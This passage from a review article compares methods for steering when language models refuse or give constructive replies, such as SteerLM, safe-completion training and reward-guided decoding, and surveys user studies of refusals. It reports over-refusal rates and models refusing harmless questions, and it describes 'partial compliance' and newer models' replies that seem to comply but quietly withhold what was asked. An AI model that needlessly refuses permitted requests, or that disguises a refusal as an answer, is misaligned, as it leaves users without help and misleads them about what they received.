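GPT-4 judged the models' responses to 80 prompts. SteerLM, with 43 billion parameters, scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total, and a version built on Llama 2 13B scored 102.6%. An open 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF scored 94.2%, slightly above the 93.2% scored by its counterpart without RLHF.

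The models differed in size, pretraining and data, so these numbers can't show that conditional fine-tuning beats RLHF. SteerLM's answers were also about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers. Twelve human judges preferred SteerLM too, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

Dong and colleagues' more useful experiment changed only the labels, keeping the base model and conversations the same. Fine-tuning on all the conversations without scores gave 79.7% of ChatGPT's total, and adding human scores raised this to 96.2%. This fits the theory, since many of the conversations were poor. The experiment didn't include a model trained without labels on only the good replies, which in theory should do about as well as the model trained with scores. Guanaco, a larger model trained on only the top-rated replies in the same collection, reached 102.4%.

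Raising SteerLM's toxicity setting made its replies more toxic on average, but most replies at the highest setting were still not highly toxic. On 100 prompts chosen because they had drawn bad replies from other models, its average toxicity score rose from 0.063 at the lowest setting to 0.104 at the highest, on a scale that runs to 1. ChatGPT scored 0.066.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original SteerLM method forces the replies to have the requested scores. Its revised version, SteerLM 2.0, samples several replies from the initial model and uses a KL loss to move that model towards the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested scores. This brings the method closer to RLHF, which has an optimum of the same form. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted so far from its starting model that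 the starting model assigned its text very low probability, while DPO stayed close. That version left out some of the original steps, so the result is weak evidence against the original.

SteerLM is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that scores in the training data can make mediocre conversations useful, but its comparisons with RLHF used models and judges from 2023, and most of the prompts were ordinary requests for help.

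### Safe-completion training

The strongest current alternative to a control token, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, is to teach constructive replies directly with reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues start with a supervised stage. They give a reasoning model a problematic prompt and the written safety policy, and tell it to consult the policy and then answer fully, stay general, or refuse and offer an alternative. Another model discards the unsafe answers. The training examples keep the reasoning and the answer but leave out the policy, so the finished model has to recall it.

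In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes new replies and two reward models score each one. One gives a safety score s from 0 to 1, which falls with the severity of any violation. The other gives a helpfulness score h from 0 to 1, and a reply can earn it either by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying need in another way. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

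These invented scores show what this does for the paracetamol question:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The number of tablets that would cause poisoning, with no warning | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| The maximum dose, and what to do after an overdose | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The constructive reply gets clearly the highest reward. But the unsafe answer also ranks above the bare refusal, an order that a strict operator would reverse. If the unsafe answer's safety score were 0, its reward would also be 0, so the reward depends heavily on how severely the safety model penalises partial violations.

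In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One had the older, refusal-based training. They tested both on about 9,000 problematic prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. An automatic grader sorted the prompts by apparent intent.

For prompts of unclear intent, the safe-completion model was safer and somewhat more helpful. On plainly malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe overall, but the helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with relevant safety information scores 2, so much of this gain comes from refusals that now include something useful. On benign prompts, safety hardly changed and helpfulness rose slightly. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help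 with crime, although Yuan and colleagues found that its unsafe replies tended to be less harmful than the older model's.

People also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. The table gives the share of replies they judged safe and the share of comparisons in which they found each model more helpful.

| Comparison | Safe: refusal training | Safe: safe-completion | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe-completion |
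|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence than the comparison between o3 and GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. OpenAI loosened its policy on illicit behaviour when it introduced the method, allowing general information that it had previously told models to refuse. An automatic grader using the new policy might therefore favour the model trained for it. The human reviewers never saw the policy, so they had no such reason to prefer the new model.

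On 620 prompts about dangerous biology, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and safe-completion raised helpfulness by about half a point. Of the unsafe replies, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm. Some of the prompts were harmless look-alikes, but Yuan and colleagues don't report separately how often the model refused these. All the models and automatic graders are OpenAI's own.

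Safe-completion training therefore achieves without a token much of what Si and colleagues want from their constructive mode. It also has the advantage of letting the model decide how much to say for each prompt, which a supplied token doesn't. The model's choice among the three kinds of reply resembles a predicted token, but it happens in the model's reasoning, where the operator can't set a threshold or override it.

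That limits what an operator can switch. A toxicology service might want full answers about lethal doses, and a school might want every such question sent to a nurse. Neither has a trained setting for this. They can write the request in the system prompt, with the uncertainties described earlier, but changing the trained policy means producing new examples and repeating the training. Adding a control token for each kind of reply to the supervised stage would test whether the tokens still control the replies after reinforcement learning.

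### Steering with a reward while the model writes

It is also possible to apply a reward at run time without retraining the main model. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, first fine-tune a copy of a model on harmful answers, work out which parameters changed most, and push the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. They then train a second model to favour five qualities: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgemental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness. For each new token, the software combines the two models' predictions:

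p(next token) ∝ p(main model) × p(reward model)^(1/β)

This is the RLHF optimum applied one token at a time. If the main model assigns two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reward model assigns them 0.2 and 0.8, then with β = 1 the second word's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.73.

The operator sets five weights that add up to 1, and the reward model adapts to them. Banerjee and colleagues report less unsafe output on five safety benchmarks. The weights give finer control over tone than a handful of tokens would and can be changed without training, but a second model has to run for each word. They set the relative emphasis on qualities such as empathy and truthfulness, and can't make the model refuse one topic and discuss another. Because the weights must add up to 1, giving more to empathy also leaves less for truthfulness, which is questionable in a conversation about medicine.

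### The approaches side by side

Only some of these comparisons hold both the starting model and the data fixed. The trained versions in *MOSAIC* do, although it is unclear what the fine-tuned model was told. The same is true of the supervised and DPO stages of CoSAlign, the two fine-tuned versions of Pythia, and SteerLM with and without labels. OpenAI's controlled pair differs only in the safety training being tested. The comparisons of SteerLM with ChatGPT, GPT-5 with o3, and Mancelle-3B with Qwen change too much at once for the results to be attributed to the method alone.

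The over-refusal figures below come from different sets of prompts, so only those marked as from the *MOSAIC* test can be compared with each other. A dash means there is no comparable refusal rate for harmless prompts.

| Approach | To change the policy | Over-refusal | Control after deployment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Edit the text | 10–14% (*MOSAIC* test) | Any policy, but small models follow it unreliably | Several tests, mostly of small or older models |
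| Training to follow written policies | Edit the text | — | Any policy, less reliably for new kinds of risk | Fixed model and data, with human judges for part of it |
| Supplied token | Choose another trained token, or retrain | At most about 3% (XSTest, constructive token) | Switches between trained kinds of reply | Clear switching, but mostly one team and its own classifier |
| Predicted token | Move a threshold, or retrain | 11–15% (CoCoNot contrast prompts) | Raises or lowers refusals, by category if trained | Three models, with an uneven gain |
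| Learned embeddings | Train a few tokens per topic | 2–4% (*MOSAIC* test, 8B model) | Turns topics on and off | One study, with synthetic prompts and a fixed refusal |
| Preference optimisation alone | Retrain | About 29% (ORPO, *MOSAIC* test) | No trained switch | Mixed: weak with ORPO, strong with DPO |
| Safe-completion training | Rewrite the policy and retrain | — | No trained switch | Well-controlled and checked by people, but only by the developer |
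| Reward-guided decoding | Change the weights | — | Adjusts the emphasis among five qualities | One study, not tested beside the other approaches here |

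## What refusals and constructive replies do in a conversation

Most of the scores in these comparisons come from classifiers, other language models or paid graders rather than from people who needed the answer. Constructive replies are supposed to help those people more than refusals do. User studies show fairly clearly that people like flat refusals least, but the evidence that constructive replies leave them better off is much weaker.

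### How people rate refusals

Wester and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran two studies of how people react when a chatbot denies their requests. One study covered requests beyond the chatbot's technical ability, and the other covered requests restricted by policy. They compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting denials. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

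Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three kinds of refusal from that work and added "partial compliance", which gives general information but leaves out usable detail without saying so. They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated prewritten GPT-4o replies to eight questions, for a total of 3,840 ratings.

Each question came with a motive for the participant to adopt. Someone asking how to recover deleted messages from a phone might be helping a relative who had lost family photos, or trying to expose another person's private conversations. Every participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, worked out from the published regression:

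| Reply | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

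The differences are large. A flat refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points over a full answer, and partial compliance raised it by 1.11.

The study's questions were mostly harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and people would be annoyed if a chatbot refused to answer them. The study is therefore better evidence about over-refusal than about requests that could do real damage.

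It also included no fully constructive reply. The closest was a refusal that offered related information, which scored only slightly higher for helpfulness than a refusal that gave a reason, and no higher for satisfaction. Offering "general resources" is very different from telling someone the maximum dose of paracetamol and when to call an ambulance.

The kind of reply explained about 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the participant's motive explained less than 0.1%. Participants thought the chatbot had behaved most ethically when it gave them what they asked for, even when their role was to plan something malicious. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not have stayed in role, but the result is still a good reason not to judge safety by user ratings.

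Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with a malicious motive react more negatively to a refusal, but their coefficients don't support this. The regression includes a separate term for whether the reply suited the motive, but the motive and the kind of reply already determine that, so the model can't separate the effects. Adding up all the terms gives the drop in satisfaction compared with a full answer to a benign request. A flat refusal lowers satisfaction by 3.94 points with a benign motive and 3.28 with a malicious one. For partial compliance, the drops are almost equal, at 1.56 and 1.58.

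Refusals have also changed since GPT-4o. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found an apology in 94% of GPT-4o's refusals, 40% of GPT-5's and 4% of GPT-5.3's. People may react differently to the newer style.

### People in distress

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Four were actively suicidal at the time. More common causes were a conflict or loss involving someone close, or an existing condition getting worse.

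After the conversation, 60% took a step supported by good evidence. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). None reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person found the repeated recommendation frustrating and went to sleep.

These figures are encouraging for constructive replies, but they come from volunteers recruited through a mental health charity, 79% of whom were satisfied with the conversation. People whose conversations went very badly are less likely to have answered. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the 60% might have taken the same step without a chatbot. The helpline result is also hard to interpret because just over half of the respondents had never tried a helpline before. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that helplines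 do help the people who contact them.

A model with control tokens would make a controlled comparison easier. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either constructive replies or refusals from the same model, then ask them a week later what they had done. They would have to start with sensitive subjects that carry little immediate danger.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals more directly. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Survey participants read refusals based on news reports and Reddit posts and rated each from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful).

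The professionals' average was 4.07 and the users' was 3.64, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation that could easily be chance in a group this small. Participants also rated the long-term effects of refusals higher than the immediate ones (4.07 against 3.49). This hints that a refusal may do some good even if it hurts at the time, although participants were judging scenarios and nobody followed up with the people involved.

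One interviewee's experience fits that pattern. He was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. He also lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

Others had good reasons to resent the advice they got. A man felt infantilised when he remarked that a single drink now made him tired and was told to see a doctor. A woman with a disability said that suggestions such as a walk outside could make her distress worse. A classifier might well have counted both replies as constructive, because they offered something besides a refusal.

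### Refusals that look like answers

Partial compliance did best among the types of refusal in Zheng and colleagues' study, but it hides the refusal. Participants still rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a stated reason. In a single exchange, they had little chance of noticing what was missing.

Regular users may notice soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said these can feel gentler to newcomers, but she had come to prefer hard refusals because they were easy to recognise. Soft refusals made her unsure when the chatbot was still responding to her.

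In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on social issues. Some replies implied that the model was complying but did not do what the user had asked. The paper describes such replies as increasingly common in newer models like GPT-5.

This could be dangerous with the paracetamol question. A vague reply that the harmful amount depends on body weight and general health looks like an answer, and someone who has already taken too much might not realise they need help. A constructive reply can leave out the lethal dose too, but it should say so and give the person the information they need to stay safe. Users' preference for partial compliance over flat refusal is therefore only indirect evidence for constructive replies.

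### Refusals and rebuttals in later turns

A reply also becomes part of the context for the next one. If a user sends x₁, gets y₁ and then sends x₂, the model's second reply comes from

p(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂)

so the wording of a refusal can affect what the model does when the user asks again.

*Rethinking Harmless Refusals When Fine-Tuning Foundation Models* (Pop, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with four versions of GPT-4. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It also provides evidence only about models, since it didn't measure how people reacted.

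The models played a dishonest car seller, an estate agent asked to discriminate by race, or a stock trader with inside information. After an opening message that set up the unethical request, the researchers inserted one of two fixed replies or let the model write its own. The first fixed reply was a polite refusal like "I cannot assist with that". The second was a rebuttal that affirmed an ethical principle and rebuked the request. Another message then prompted the model to reason and give a final answer.

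Three of the four models gave no unethical answers after a rebuttal, but unethical answers were much more common after a polite refusal. The models were instructed to write out their reasoning, and they did so almost every time after a rebuttal but often skipped it after a refusal.

A plausible explanation is that the rebuttal gives a reason that stays in the conversation and still applies to the next request, while the polite refusal gives none. But the two replies differed in tone as well as content, so the experiment can't show whether the rebuke mattered. A constructive reply that explained its limits without scolding might have worked just as well, but Pop and colleagues didn't test one.

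Rebukes can hurt people who meant no harm. Tang and colleagues' interviewees said that hard refusals made them feel shamed and blamed. They preferred wording that attributed the limit to the system, such as saying that it could make mistakes and didn't want to hurt them.

XSTest and CoCoNot score one reply to one prompt, so they don't show whether a model stays constructive when the user pushes back. A control token supplied in the system prompt stays in context throughout the conversation, while a model that predicts its own token predicts a new one at each turn, with its earlier replies in context.

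### How the scoring rules disagree

The same reply can get full marks in one evaluation and count as a refusal in another. Si and colleagues' constructive safety score rewards constructive replies by rule, whether or not they helped anyone. The judge in *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) checks whether a voice assistant refuses to use a tool, and it would count a redirection to legal alternatives as a refusal.

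*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tells its human evaluators to count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. This rule makes sense for the paper's prompts, which are harmless and only look harmful. But if a prompt asked for a nerve agent, a safe and useful reply would count as a refusal under the same rule, just as "I can't help with that" would.

Reward models add a third standard for judging replies. Zheng and colleagues tested five of them, along with GPT-4o as a judge, on the same kinds of reply they had shown to people. Partial compliance often ranked last among the refusals, and several models ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. RLHF with such a reward model would push a chatbot towards the replies that people liked least, though that may be the right result when the motive is malicious.

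A rating given right after a reply can also miss harm that builds over time. An advocate who runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder told Ajmani and colleagues that seeking reassurance is a common compulsion, and that a chatbot's answers can reinforce it. A calm, accurate answer to each anxious question would probably get a good rating while the condition got worse. She suggested that the chatbot sometimes help the person tolerate not knowing.

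### Who decides what is prosocial

Someone has to choose the standard before a model can learn it. In ProsocialDialog, crowd workers chose the social norms, while Si et al. and OpenAI trained their models on written company policies. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, from Ai2, the research institute behind CoCoNot, sets an expected reply for each category of request, ranging from direct refusal to an answer with a disclaimer. The paper argues that some harmless-looking questions shouldn't get a direct answer either, because an answer to "What's the best country?" could be biased and an answer to "Name Earth's two moons" could be false.

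These choices can come across as moral judgements. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the stakes with the user, despite their apologetic openings. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees asked a chatbot about ritual uses of a prayer, and it replied that it couldn't break curses for her. She found this kind of deflection insulting and thought the system was applying Western norms to her religious practice.

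The case for firm refusal is strongest in a crisis. Several professionals in that study argued that referral to a human is the safest default because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take a chatbot's words. A therapist can see the person and try to repair the relationship after an unwelcome intervention. The professionals accepted that a referral may feel like abandonment, but thought continuing the conversation was riskier.

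The case for engagement is that some people use a chatbot because they have nobody to turn to or are reluctant to ask. About a third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had no professional or friend available at the time, a third feared being judged, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Sending these people back to human help may achieve little if the chatbot doesn't address what kept them from it. They can also try another chatbot, as one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees did with Gemini after ChatGPT refused.

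Engaging with a user can also reveal what they need. One clinician said that if someone in her practice asked where to find methamphetamine, she would ask what they hoped to get from it, because a landlord might have offered to waive their rent in exchange for the drug. A constructive reply could include the same question without information on where to buy the drug.

Despite their differences, users and professionals in both studies saw a role for chatbots as first aid or as a bridge to other people. One clinician suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would be more likely to use, which gives them a choice instead of only a phone number. Experts in the study by Ajmani and colleagues suggested asking whom the person could turn to tomorrow.

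There is still no agreement on how long a chatbot should keep talking to someone who won't seek help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studies this by having a user with suicidal thoughts decline outside help up to ten times. It records whether the chatbot keeps recommending help, asks what is stopping the person, or presents itself as their source of support. These measurements depend on which AI judge reads the replies. When four judges read the same 200 replies, the share in which they found an acknowledgement of the chatbot's limitations ranged from 3.8% to 14.0%, although they ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order.

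The law may also limit an operator's choice between refusing and engaging. California's Senate Bill 243, approved in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. Tang and colleagues warn that such rules may encourage standard replies that are easy to defend legally, much like the generic referrals their interviewees found dismissive.
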